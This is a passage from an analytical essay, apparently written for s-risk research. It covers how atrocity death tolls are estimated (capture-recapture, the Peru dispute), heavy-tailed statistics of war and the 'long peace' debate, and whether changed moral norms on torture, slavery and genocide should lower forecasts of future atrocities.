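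The claim that the population halved is the weak point, because nobody knew how large it had been. Early travellers such as Henry Morton Stanley extrapolated from the villages they saw along the rivers. If 9 million people were left at the end, which is close to one estimate for 1907, a starting population of 19 million would mean a loss of 10 million. Lowering the starting figure by 37 percent, to 12 million, would lower the loss by 70 percent, to 3 million.

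A fall in population also includes people who fled across a border and children who were never born because the birth rate collapsed, so it differs from the number of deaths. Many of those who died had sleeping sickness or smallpox. Leopold's regime bears much of the blame for these deaths too, since forced labour, hunger and flight helped disease spread, but they don't belong in a count of massacres.

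The evidence for how the Congo regime behaved is much better than the evidence for how many people died. Jules Marchal, a Belgian diplomat, went into the archives to refute the claim that half the population had died, and found a reign of terror he had known nothing about. If the death toll were 1.2 million, the Congo would drop out of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but it would still show that people will mutilate and kill on a huge scale for rubber.

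### Estimating the victims nobody listed

When several groups have each compiled a list of named victims, statisticians can estimate how many victims are missing from every list. They call the method multiple systems estimation. It is also known as capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count fish. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and counts how many marked fish turn up in the next.

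Suppose a church has a list of 400 victims and a human rights group has a list of 300, and 60 names are on both. Together they name 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 people. The church listed 60 of the group's 300 victims, or 20 percent. If it also found 20 percent of all victims, then its 400 names are a fifth of the total:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{60} = 2{,}000$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of shared names. The estimate implies that 1,360 victims are on neither list. The standard formula gives an uncertainty of about 400 in either direction from chance alone.

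That margin assumes that being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. Suppose that 2,000 people died, but both groups collected names from the same social media pages. The lists might then share 120 names, and the estimate would fall to 1,000. If the groups worked on opposite sides of a front line, they might share only 30 names, and the estimate would rise to 4,000. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* reports that two of the lists of people killed in the protests of 2018–19 both drew on social media.

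Lists can be dependent even if their authors never meet. Suppose 1,000 of the victims lived in towns and 1,000 in remote villages. The church finds 35 percent of the town victims and 5 percent of the villagers, and the human rights group finds 27 percent and 3 percent. The lists still have 400 and 300 names, but they now share about 96, nearly all from the towns, and the formula gives 1,250 victims instead of 2,000. Estimating towns and villages separately removes this bias, but the expected number of shared village names is only 1.5. The village estimate is 1,500 with one shared name and 750 with two, and with none the formula gives no estimate.

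This is why statisticians want lists that overlap a lot. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) derives a minimum for the uncertainty of such estimates. The minimum rises when the lists include fewer victims, when they overlap less, and when some victims are much easier to find than others. No method can count people who had no chance of being on any list, such as a family whose killers left no witnesses.

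### The dispute over Peru

The best-known argument about the method concerns Peru, where the Maoist Shining Path guerrillas fought the state from 1980 to 2000. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission received reports of about 24,000 people dead or disappeared. *How many Peruvians have died* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003), written for the commission, estimated that about 69,000 had died, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 61,000 to 78,000. It attributed 46 percent of the deaths to the Shining Path and 30 percent to the state.

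Most of the lists gave the opposite impression, attributing more killings to the state than to the guerrillas. COMISEDH, a human rights organisation, had recorded 2,933 killings by the state and 78 by the guerrillas. Nearly all the known Shining Path killings were on the commission's own list, so there was very little overlap with other lists from which to estimate the unrecorded killings. The analysts instead estimated the total killings by both sides and subtracted their estimate of the state's killings.

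The economist Silvio Rendon argued in 2019 that the subtraction had distorted the result. He estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine of the 59 regions where the lists overlapped enough, then extrapolated to the rest. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total, and attributed 18,341 to the Shining Path and a larger number to the state.

Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the 2003 study, replied that this last number was impossible. Peru's ministry for women had since published a large survey of victims. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Ball works, combines that survey with the earlier lists and assigns a likely perpetrator to records that lacked one. This gives 19,636 known victims of the Shining Path. Manrique-Vallier and Ball also objected to the choice of regions. Lists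 overlap most where few victims are missing from them, so picking the regions with enough overlap favours low estimates.

In a rejoinder, Rendon pointed out that an estimate is a range, and that the new count of known victims was compatible with his estimate. He added that the commission's models predicted negative numbers of killings in 26 regions and met the commission's own standards in only one of 58.

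His point about the range is weaker than it sounds. HRDAG gives his interval as 15,637 to 21,045, which does include 19,636. But the true total also includes victims whom nobody has listed, and to stay within the interval there could be at most about 1,400 of them. Treating the 2003 data and the ministry's survey as two lists gives:

| | Shining Path victims |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 4,340 |
| Only in the 2003 data | 6,294 |
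| Only in the ministry's survey | 9,002 |
| On neither list (6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340) | 13,055 |
| Total | 32,691 |

HRDAG warns against relying on this calculation, because the lists weren't independent and some victims were easier to find than others. Still, the figure of 13,055 would have to be more than nine times too high for Rendon's interval to be correct. His criticism of the subtraction is stronger, and Manrique-Vallier and Ball agreed that parts of the commission's approach needed improving.

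They later dropped the subtraction. Using seven lists and a model that allows for differences in how easy victims are to find, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend an estimate of 58,234 deaths. Under weaker starting assumptions about how likely victims were to be listed, their estimate rises to 65,958. Most of the increase is in estimated killings by the state, which rise from about 22,000 to 29,000. The probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state falls from close to 100 percent to about 90 percent. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) uses another model to estimate about 68,000 deaths, and finds that the range widens as the model allows more complicated dependence between lists.

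These estimates share most of their data, and in several cases their authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. But it seems safe to conclude that the true toll was at least twice the 24,000 reported to the commission, and the Shining Path probably killed more people than the state did. Anyone relying on the human rights groups' lists in 2000 would have been wrong about both the size of the toll and which side killed more.

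### Why better monitoring can make the present look worse

Suppose a government tortures 1,000 people a year and monitors learn of 20 percent of them. Twenty years later it tortures 500 a year, and monitors learn of 60 percent. Reported cases have risen from 200 to 300 a year, although the number of people tortured has halved.

Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, looked for this effect in the two most used datasets, the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI dataset. In both, coders read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and give each country a score. The two organisations' human rights work has grown greatly. The State Department had one person responsible for human rights in the early 1970s and more than 100 by the end of the Clinton administration. Amnesty's staff grew from 40 to 150 between 1976 and 1981. State Department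 entries on Latin American countries lengthened by about 344 words a year from 1981 to 2006.

Clark and Sikkink found that countries with longer entries got slightly worse scores, even after controlling for the severity of abuse. For the State Department reports, the effect was about 0.003 points per 1,000 words on a scale from 0 to 1, so 25 years of growth in entry length would account for roughly 0.03 points. However, they had to control for severity in one organisation's reports by using the score from the other's. If both organisations were learning more over time, that control would hide part of the effect.

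The scales also distinguish poorly between levels of severe abuse. CIRI gives its worst score for political killing to any country with 50 or more cases in a year, so a government that kills 5,000 people in one year and 60 in a later year gets the same score for both. Clark and Sikkink found that Brazil's scores for later years of widespread police abuse were similar to its scores for earlier years of large-scale disappearances and deaths.

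Monitors may also have started condemning conduct that they would once have let pass. Christopher Fariss tried to correct for such a changing standard of accountability in a 2014 article in the *American Political Science Review*. His model estimates a country's true level of repression, which can't be observed directly, from many indicators at once. It assumes that the standard behind records of genocide and mass killing stayed fixed, but allows the standard behind the report-based scores to change over time. Mass killings became rarer while the scores stayed roughly flat, so the model's estimates indicate that monitors became stricter and that respect for human rights improved.

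David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged this in the same journal in 2018. They replaced the model's data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and got the same improving trend. When they gave all the indicators similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied in 2019 that the improvement holds up in alternative models. He may be right that standards have risen, which would matter for any claim that violence is declining. But the random-number test shows that his original trend came from the data on mass killing. A government can stop massacring people and go on torturing them, so the trend is only indirect evidence about torture.

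### Satellites, phones and closed borders

It has become harder to hide a massacre completely, though governments and armies can still keep investigators out. When the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, communications were largely down and outside investigators could not get in. Within days, analysts at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab examined satellite images and found objects the size of human bodies and reddish patches on the ground. Fighters had also filmed themselves shooting unarmed people. The images and videos were strong evidence of mass killing but a poor basis for counting the dead, because satellite images don't show bodies inside buildings or in graves, and fighters choose what to film.

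Names are more useful for counting deaths. Israel kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently, and the death toll became a political dispute. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that some people argue the Gaza Ministry of Health's figures are too low, because they leave out indirect deaths and people under the rubble, while others suggest that the ministry inflates them. Recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

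*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) analyses three lists that together name 29,271 people who died of injuries in the Gaza Strip between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. One list, drawn from social media, adds 1,469 people whom the other two missed, but the age or month of death is missing for two-thirds of them. The other records are essentially complete. An earlier analysis of the same lists, by Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2025, estimated about 64,000 deaths from injury, more than twice the number of people named.

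### Checks to make on a quoted death toll

1. Find out how someone arrived at the number. A list of names, a statistical estimate and the difference between two censuses can all appear in a table as "deaths".
2. Check whose deaths it includes. Soldiers, famine victims and people who died in epidemics may or may not be in it, and a "population loss" may include people who emigrated or were never born.
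3. Follow the citations back to the first source. Ten books that repeat the same chronicle are one piece of evidence.
4. Compare the toll with the number of people who lived there at the time, and with the population a century later.
5. Ask whom the people keeping the records would have missed. If the toll is a multiple systems estimate, look at how many names the lists share and whether their authors used the same sources.
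6. Don't take a narrow range for certainty. According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), 76 percent of the 293,658 events in a leading conflict dataset have only one trusted estimate, which the coders enter as the low, best and high figure alike. For another 7 percent, they enter the reported deaths only in the high figure and put the best estimate at zero.
7. Repeat the argument with the lowest credible figure. A claim that something can happen will usually survive this, while a ranking of atrocities or a trend over time may not.

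## Judging trends and worst cases from a few very large events

A few events account for most of the deaths from mass violence, so even with a list of correct death tolls, it would be hard to tell whether such violence is getting rarer or how bad the next case could be. Most of the statistical work on this problem concerns wars. The Correlates of War project, the standard source, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. By comparison, the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was only 1.6 times as tall as the average American.

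### The arithmetic of heavy tails

In the 1940s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, the same kind of curve that fits the tolls of terrorist attacks. If an event is larger than some threshold $u$, the chance that it is also larger than a bigger size $x$ is

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Setting $x$ to ten times $u$ gives $10^{-\alpha}$, which does not depend on the threshold $u$. A war with more than 10,000 deaths is therefore as likely to pass 100,000 as a war with more than a million is to pass ten million. The tail is heavier when $\alpha$ is smaller.

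| $\alpha$ | Chance that an event above a threshold is over ten times the threshold | Median size of an event that breaks the record, as a multiple of the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 |

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) estimates an exponent of 1.53 from the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. That exponent describes the probability of each exact size, and the $\alpha$ in the formula above is one less, or 0.53. About 30 percent of the wars that pass a threshold should therefore also pass ten times that threshold. Using 1.53 as $\alpha$ would wrongly give 3 percent.

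When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of any sample depends mainly on whether it includes an extremely large event. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 93,334 battle deaths for the 38 wars between states since 1946. One more war the size of the Second World War would raise that average to about 517,000.

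The largest past event is a poor guide to the worst case for the same reason. If $\alpha$ is 0.53 and the formula still holds, a war that breaks the record has an even chance of killing more than 60 million people in battle, and a 30 percent chance of killing more than 166 million. The formula doesn't account for how many soldiers states could raise, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Still, treating the Second World War as the worst case assumes a ceiling that the data don't show.

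In their 2025 paper, Clauset and his co-authors also examined how wars reach such different sizes. They took yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and divided each year's toll by the previous year's. Large wars had mostly become large by escalating, rather than by starting large or lasting unusually long. Each further year of fighting carried roughly a 10 percent risk that the yearly toll would double and a 1 percent risk that it would grow tenfold or more. Because these changes multiply, a few consecutive years of escalation can turn a small war into an enormous one.

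Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less deadly. Wars between states showed no such tendency, though the evidence for them is thin (97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts). Under this model of escalation, hardly anything about a war's final size is determined when it begins. For a hypothetical American civil war starting in 2025, most simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and 1 million. The data cover only deaths in battle, so they don't show whether massacres of civilians escalate in the same way.

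### Why a quiet period proves little

*An End to War*, a summary of research by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, puts the average over the past five centuries at about two systemic wars a century, meaning wars that engulf the major powers. Suppose that such wars arrive at random, once in 50 years on average. The chance of going 80 years without one is

$$e^{-80/50} \approx 0.20$$

A run of luck with a 20 percent chance is not remarkable. If the true rate had fallen to one event in 100 years, the chance of 80 quiet years would be 45 percent, or 2.2 times as high. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now think the lower one has a probability of about 69 percent, which is some evidence of improvement but far from proof.

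When an event hasn't happened in $n$ years, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound on its yearly chance. If the yearly chance is $p$, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a $p$ of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the yearly chance were higher than this 95 percent upper bound, $n$ years without the event would have less than a 5 percent chance. Eighty years without an event give a bound of 3.75 percent a year, or about one event every 27 years. People who find those eighty years reassuring probably have a much lower rate in mind.

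The rule also assumes that the risk was the same every year. If a new weapon changed the risk in 1990, only the 36 years since then count, and the bound rises to 8.3 percent. Large populations of digital minds have never existed, so there are no years to count and the rule gives no bound on how often they would come to harm.

### The case for a decline and the first replies

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker compiled statistics on many kinds of violence and reported declines in every kind he could analyse, which he credited to modern states, commerce and cosmopolitan attitudes, among other causes. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that his case about war rested on a much shorter period. It relied on what the historian John Lewis Gaddis had named the "long peace" since 1945, and on a further decline after the Cold War. Pinker knew about heavy tails,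 and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". He and his critics disagree about how much the peace since 1945 proves.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The tail was so heavy that the average toll appeared to be infinite, with an $\alpha$ of about 0.67. But no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore took the world population of 7.2 billion as an upper bound $H$ and transformed each toll $Y$, where $L$ is the smallest toll under study:

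$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

The transformation hardly changes the tolls that have occurred. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million. A toll of 3.6 billion would become about 5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population would become infinite. Because the transformed tolls have no ceiling, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a standard heavy-tailed curve to them and convert the result back into a finite average.

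They call the result the "shadow mean". With every toll scaled to today's population, they estimate it at 36.9 million deaths for conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people, compared with a recorded mean of 17.7 million. They argue that the records understate the danger by half because 2,000 years is too short a period to include the rarest and largest wars. That conclusion depends on the curve also fitting wars much larger than any observed, since no conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of humanity. The bound holds only while the possible victims are the people alive on Earth.

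To account for uncertain tolls, they drew a number at random between the lowest and highest published estimates for each conflict, such as 8 million and 36 million for the An Lushan rebellion. This barely changed the shape of the tail, and dropping up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times over, almost never made it much lighter. The estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore robust to scattered errors, but errors that all point the same way, such as habitual exaggeration by medieval chroniclers, could still distort a trend.

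Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb considered sixty years without one far too short to show a decline. If such conflicts arrive at random, the chance of sixty years without one is 52 percent. However, the average covers 2,000 years, and for most of that time the world's population was less than a tenth of today's. When casualty figures are scaled to today's population, the average gap is 35 years and the chance falls to 18 percent. Cirillo and Taleb also found that large conflicts since 1500 were consistent with a constant rate, but a test covering five centuries could easily miss a change in the last seven decades. They concede in one passage that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change.

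Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the long peace more directly. He used the 95 Correlates of War conflicts and counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed, keeping the real dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the real list. In 62 percent of these histories, some period of at least 64 years was as peaceful as the real post-war period.

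The 62 percent figure allows for a quiet spell anywhere in the two centuries, which is appropriate for someone who noticed the long peace first and then asked whether it was luck. Someone who already had a reason to expect a change in 1945, such as nuclear weapons, can test those years specifically. If the 24 large wars had begun in random years, the chance of five or fewer beginning after 1939 would be about 10 percent. This is stronger evidence of a change, but it doesn't meet the usual 5 percent standard.

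Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically distinguishable from luck. This mostly reflects how little one can learn from 95 wars, though people often cite it as evidence that nothing has changed. Large wars began half as often after 1939 as before, which is about as much improvement as one might hope for from alliances and trade. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten that time.

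Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 book. Spagat and colleagues report that he fitted one power law to wars from 1816 through the Second World War and another to later wars, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that both had the same slope. But this comparison bears only on how large wars become once they start, so the slopes could match even if wars had become rarer. Braumoeller has also argued that countries are about as ready to fight as they were two centuries ago, after accounting for whether they can reach each other.

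### The search for a turning point

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for the date, if any, that best divides the series into two parts with different distributions. They used the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled the sizes of all of them, including the small ones. Their best estimate was 1950, when they think the distribution of battle deaths might have changed for the better. The date is far from settled, since an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, picked 1965.

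Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. The change around 1910 counts against optimism, because if the process behind wars worsened once, within a few years and after a fairly calm century in Europe, it could do so again.

Some of the results depend on whether war size is measured in absolute deaths or relative to world population. Spagat and van Weezel included civil wars and tested only 1945 and 1950 as possible turning points. They found a downward shift from 1950 only when they measured wars in battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 also puts the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War in the violent period, which strengthens the result considerably. Van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of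 positive check?* (2020) found no decline in absolute war sizes, but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle was lower from 1947 onwards. He put the probability of that decline at 0.66 or more.

*After the Hemoclysm* makes the best case for a decline so far, because it uses better data. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War list includes only wars between states that Britain and France recognised. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel instead used Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the fighters belonged to recognised states. Wars began much less often after 1950. The decline was still clear for wars above the median size, and clearer when they divided deaths by world population.

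They also give a historical reason for the date. The Korean War came close to going nuclear, and each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country. In their view, the superpowers learned from it to manage their rivalry and to fight limited wars.

Part of the fall in battle deaths comes from better military medicine, which saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Spagat and colleagues count this as a real part of the decline. That is reasonable for measuring how many people die, but a forecaster who wants to know whether people have become less willing to kill should leave that part out.

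*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change more precisely by adding a second kind of evidence suggested by Pinker, the frequency of certain words in books. This works only if the vocabulary of books and the size of wars changed at the same moment and for related reasons. The paper calls that a strong assumption, and it is hard to see why the two would have changed in the same year.

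These datasets all end before the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which is easily big enough to count as one of Clauset's large wars. A single war doesn't rule out a lower rate, but it makes it harder to claim that large wars between states are obsolete.

### Deaths per head and total deaths

Deaths per head measure the risk to a randomly chosen person, while total deaths measure the number of people killed. A war that kills 1 million people in a world of 1 billion has the same deaths per head as one that kills 4 million in a world of 4 billion, but the second war has four times as many victims.

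Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because this assumes that violence grows in step with the number of people. If Canada's population doubled, nobody would expect a war in Yemen to become more deadly. World population has also grown so fast that dividing by it makes nearly any series of wars appear to decline. The objection applies to claims about what causes wars, but deaths per head are still the right measure of whether people are safer, as they are for murder.

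Reasoning about s-risks requires the absolute number of victims, because an s-risk is defined by the total amount of suffering. If the share of people who are tortured fell by 90 percent while the population grew a thousandfold, there would be a hundred times as many victims. A forecaster can still use a per-person rate by multiplying it by the future population, but has to argue that the rate would stay the same in a much larger population, since past wars didn't grow in proportion to population.

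### Which claims the record supports

There is good evidence that conventional wars have begun less often since 1950, and that the average person has been less likely to die in one. But the evidence about the largest wars is too thin for a confident claim in either direction. Clauset's statement that the probability of a large war "appears to have remained constant" goes further than his test allows, and so does any claim that the long peace has made a third world war unlikely. A trend in ordinary violence can't show whether the risk of the largest wars has changed either. GiveWell broadly accepts Pinker's thesis but suggests that the worst possible catastrophe has grown.

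For s-risk researchers, the most useful result is that the worst event so far is a bad estimate of the worst event possible. This result comes mainly from counts of battle deaths, which are a narrow measure even of war. Project Mars lists about 100,000 people killed in action in the Taiping Rebellion, although total deaths were in the tens of millions. Extending the same curve to torture, slavery or the treatment of digital minds requires a separate reason to think their scale varies in the same way.

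## Deciding how much changed moral norms should lower the estimate

Any rate of atrocity based on past centuries includes practices that nearly every government now forbids. In 1750, slave traders sailed legally under most European flags, courts across much of Europe tortured suspects to get confessions, and a king who conquered a province could expect other kings to recognize it as his. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. Most European states gave up judicial torture between about 1750 and 1830, and the members of the United Nations renounced conquest in 1945. A forecaster therefore has good reason to set the estimate below the historical rate.

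How much to lower the estimate depends on what changed. People may have come to believe that a practice is wrong, lawmakers may have banned it, or people may have stopped doing it. Only a change in behaviour directly reduces the number of victims. Mauritania's government abolished slavery in 1981 but didn't make slaveholding a crime until 2007, and some families there still hold others in hereditary servitude.

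Behaviour can also change for reasons that have little to do with moral beliefs. The legal historian John Langbein argued that European judges gave up torture largely because new rules of proof let them punish suspects without a confession. If he is right, humane feeling explains only part of the decline, which is then weaker evidence that interrogators will refrain from torture when they badly want information again.

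### The ban on torture after 2001

In 1994 the United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exception for war or emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA interrogators nevertheless waterboarded prisoners, kept them awake for days and shut them in small boxes. In a memo of August 2002, government lawyers excluded these methods by defining torture narrowly, as pain of the intensity that accompanies organ failure or death. They didn't argue that torture was acceptable. The Senate's intelligence committee later counted at least 119 prisoners in the CIA's programme, and found that interrogators had used such methods on at least 39 of them.

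The written law against torture stayed the same while behaviour got worse, and public opinion shifted later still. Paul Gronke and other political scientists reviewed the polls and found that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, and that support reached a majority only in 2009, after Barack Obama had banned the interrogation methods.

Political scientists call a norm robust if it survives violations and open dispute. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that a norm can usually withstand arguments about whether it applies to a particular case, and is in more danger when people deny that it is right at all. The 2002 memo disputed only how far the ban on torture reached. Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink (2019) found no effect of American policy on worldwide trends, but practices did get worse in countries that had helped the CIA, especially those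 with weak legal safeguards. This supports lowering the estimate, because the ban survived a challenge from the most powerful state. But if lawyers can get around the ban by redefining torture, it gives the least protection to the prisoners whom officials most want to hurt.

More recent data are less encouraging. V-Dem, a research institute, combines ratings from thousands of country experts. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 33 countries where freedom from torture was substantially worse in 2025 than ten years earlier. For the first time, freedom from torture is among the 20 indicators with the most widespread decline. They think autocrats are increasingly using torture against political opponents. The experts may have become stricter, as human rights monitors may have, and a count of countries doesn't measure how many people were tortured. Still, the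 ban's survival in the 2000s doesn't show that it will last.

### Educated perpetrators

Even if panic explains the American case, education cannot be relied on to prevent anything worse. Germany had some of the best universities in the world in 1900, yet Vinding rightly describes the change between then and 1942 as extreme moral regress. The starting point was lower than the contrast suggests, though. In 1904 German troops began a genocide of the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia, so whatever norms Germans had against mass killing did not protect Africans. The end date should also be a little earlier. In DW's *Genocide's genesis?*, the historian Michael Wildt points out that hundreds of thousands of Soviet Jews had already been murdered before the Wannsee conference of January 1942.

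At the Wannsee Conference, fifteen senior officials met in a lakeside villa in Berlin to coordinate the genocide. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller's *The Participants*, ten of them had been to university and eight had doctorates, although a doctorate in law or philosophy was much easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. Officials then handled the genocide much like other government business. At follow-up meetings they discussed forced sterilisation and compulsory divorce for marriages between Jews and non-Jews. The Propaganda Ministry had reservations about the divorces because it expected the Vatican to object, which suggests that an outside moral authority could still make officials hesitate, though in this case only about marriage law.

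Wildt also studied 221 leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, the agency that ran the secret police and organised the Holocaust. *Knowing No Limits* (Arndt, 2007), a review of Wildt's book, reports that two-thirds attended university and "50 percent received doctorates". That is about 110 men if it means half of all 221, or about 74 if it means half of those who attended university. Either number is remarkably high for a country where only a few percent of young people went to university.

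These figures don't show that education makes people more murderous. Senior German officials normally had law degrees, so any list of them would include many graduates. To find out whether education helps, we would need to compare graduates with non-graduates in similar positions. Nechama Tec came closer to such a test by studying people who rescued Jews. Zygmunt Bauman's *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) reports that she found no correlation between willingness to help and class, education, religion or politics. It seems safest not to lower the estimate for education alone.

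The later lives of the Main Office's staff are more informative. Hans Rössner, who had worked there on removing Jewish influence from German culture, became director of publishing at Hannah Arendt's German publisher, and she never learned about his past. Most of his colleagues who survived the war also returned to ordinary careers. In Wildt's view, they no longer worked for an institution that let them act on their ideology, but they had not become democrats. Their beliefs may have changed little even though their behaviour changed enormously, so much of the credit for post-war West Germany belongs to its institutions rather than to moral progress.

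### Bauman and Elias on civilisation

*Modernity and the Holocaust* (Jacobsen, 2024), a chapter on Bauman's book of the same name, describes a long dispute over whether the Holocaust was a lapse into barbarism or an expression of the worst in modern society. The answer affects how much safety a forecaster can expect from further modernisation.

Norbert Elias argued in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) that Europeans learned to restrain their impulses as states took control of violence and people came to depend on more and more strangers for their living. He later treated Nazism as a breakdown of this process in a country whose people relied heavily on the state to restrain them. On this view, lowering the estimate because norms have changed is sound as long as the process continues, and a forecaster should look for signs that it is breaking down.

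Bauman objected that every ingredient of the Holocaust was normal in a modern society, including factories, railways, a chemical industry, and officials who each did one part of a job. He thought modernity made the Holocaust possible, but he rejected the claims that it was a failure of modernity or that it revealed modernity's true nature. He compared this to couples who divorced after surviving a hijacking because ordinarily good husbands had turned out to be selfish or cowardly. These men had always been capable of both kinds of behaviour, though ordinary life had favoured the good kind, and neither kind showed who they really were.

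Bauman's critics think he claimed too much. The sociologist Natan Sznaider says that Bauman made Elias a convenient opponent by portraying him as a believer in steady evolution towards a world without violence, and that Bauman gave modernity too deterministic a role. The complaint about determinism fits Bauman's rhetoric better than his stated thesis, which treats the Holocaust as a possible result of modernity, not an inevitable one. Larry Ray calls Bauman's critique of modernity partial and fragmented, and according to the blog Understanding Society (2021), Bauman's book adds little to our understanding of the Holocaust itself.

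The killing also only partly fits Bauman's picture. The Germans killed most of their Soviet Jewish victims before Wannsee in mass shootings, which required rifles and lorries but no factories. The leaders of the Security Main Office don't look much like cautious bureaucrats either. In Arndt's account, they avoided rigid procedure, reorganised their departments as the war changed, and often left their desks to command killing squads. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, although officials organised much of the killing.

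Burkitt, in *Civilization and ambivalence*, concludes that the civilising process is thoroughly ambivalent, which seems closer to the evidence than a one-sided account. Self-restraint can make people less likely to stab a neighbour in a quarrel, while better organisation lets a government kill more people once it has decided to. A forecaster who relies on Elias should therefore apply most of the discount for changed norms to private cruelty and much less to state-organised killing.

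### What Vinding's other examples support

Vinding cites the Buddhist monk Shantideva as evidence that compassionate ideas spread less easily than many people hope. Shantideva, who lived from about 685 to 763, wrote a powerful defence of compassion for all sentient beings. Some 1,300 years later, Vinding observes, humanity is still far from meeting even basic ideals of that kind. The example refutes the view that a moral argument only has to be good and available to prevail. But for most of those centuries hardly anyone outside Buddhist Asia could have read Shantideva, so the example is a weak test of what happens when most people hear the argument.

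The other example is two early defenders of animals, Lewis Gompertz (c. 1784–1861) and J. Howard Moore (1862–1916). Both wrote before factory farming and expected things to improve. Moore predicted in 1906 that his views would one day become "Public Opinion and Law". Instead, people went on to exploit and kill animals on a far greater scale. Vinding suggests that activists today may be making the same mistake if they fight present abuses and neglect the risk of much larger ones. This is his best example for s-risks because, as Baumann argues about factory farming, better technology and indifference were enough to increase the harm without people becoming any crueller.

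Vinding chose all three cases to make a point, and other cases would support a different one. In 1824, the year Gompertz published his *Moral Inquiries*, an opponent of slavery who predicted that Parliament would soon abolish it in the British colonies would have been right within a decade. Vinding uses his cases to answer someone who is certain of progress, and a few counterexamples are enough for that, but we can't use them to estimate how often moral campaigns succeed.

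### Why moral gains last or collapse

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell offer a theory of when concern for outsiders grows and shrinks. They call this concern a "luxury good". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they mean that it is likely to be widespread and stable in very favourable conditions, not that we could easily do without it.

Their explanation is evolutionary. For early humans, a stranger might bring disease or violence. Trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only losing a chance to trade or cooperate, so natural selection favoured people who were too suspicious. We have inherited a readiness to blame a whole group for one member's bad behaviour, but not to credit it for one member's kindness. In safe and prosperous societies this suspicion mostly stays dormant, but war, epidemics, scarcity or a false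 belief that such dangers exist can activate it.

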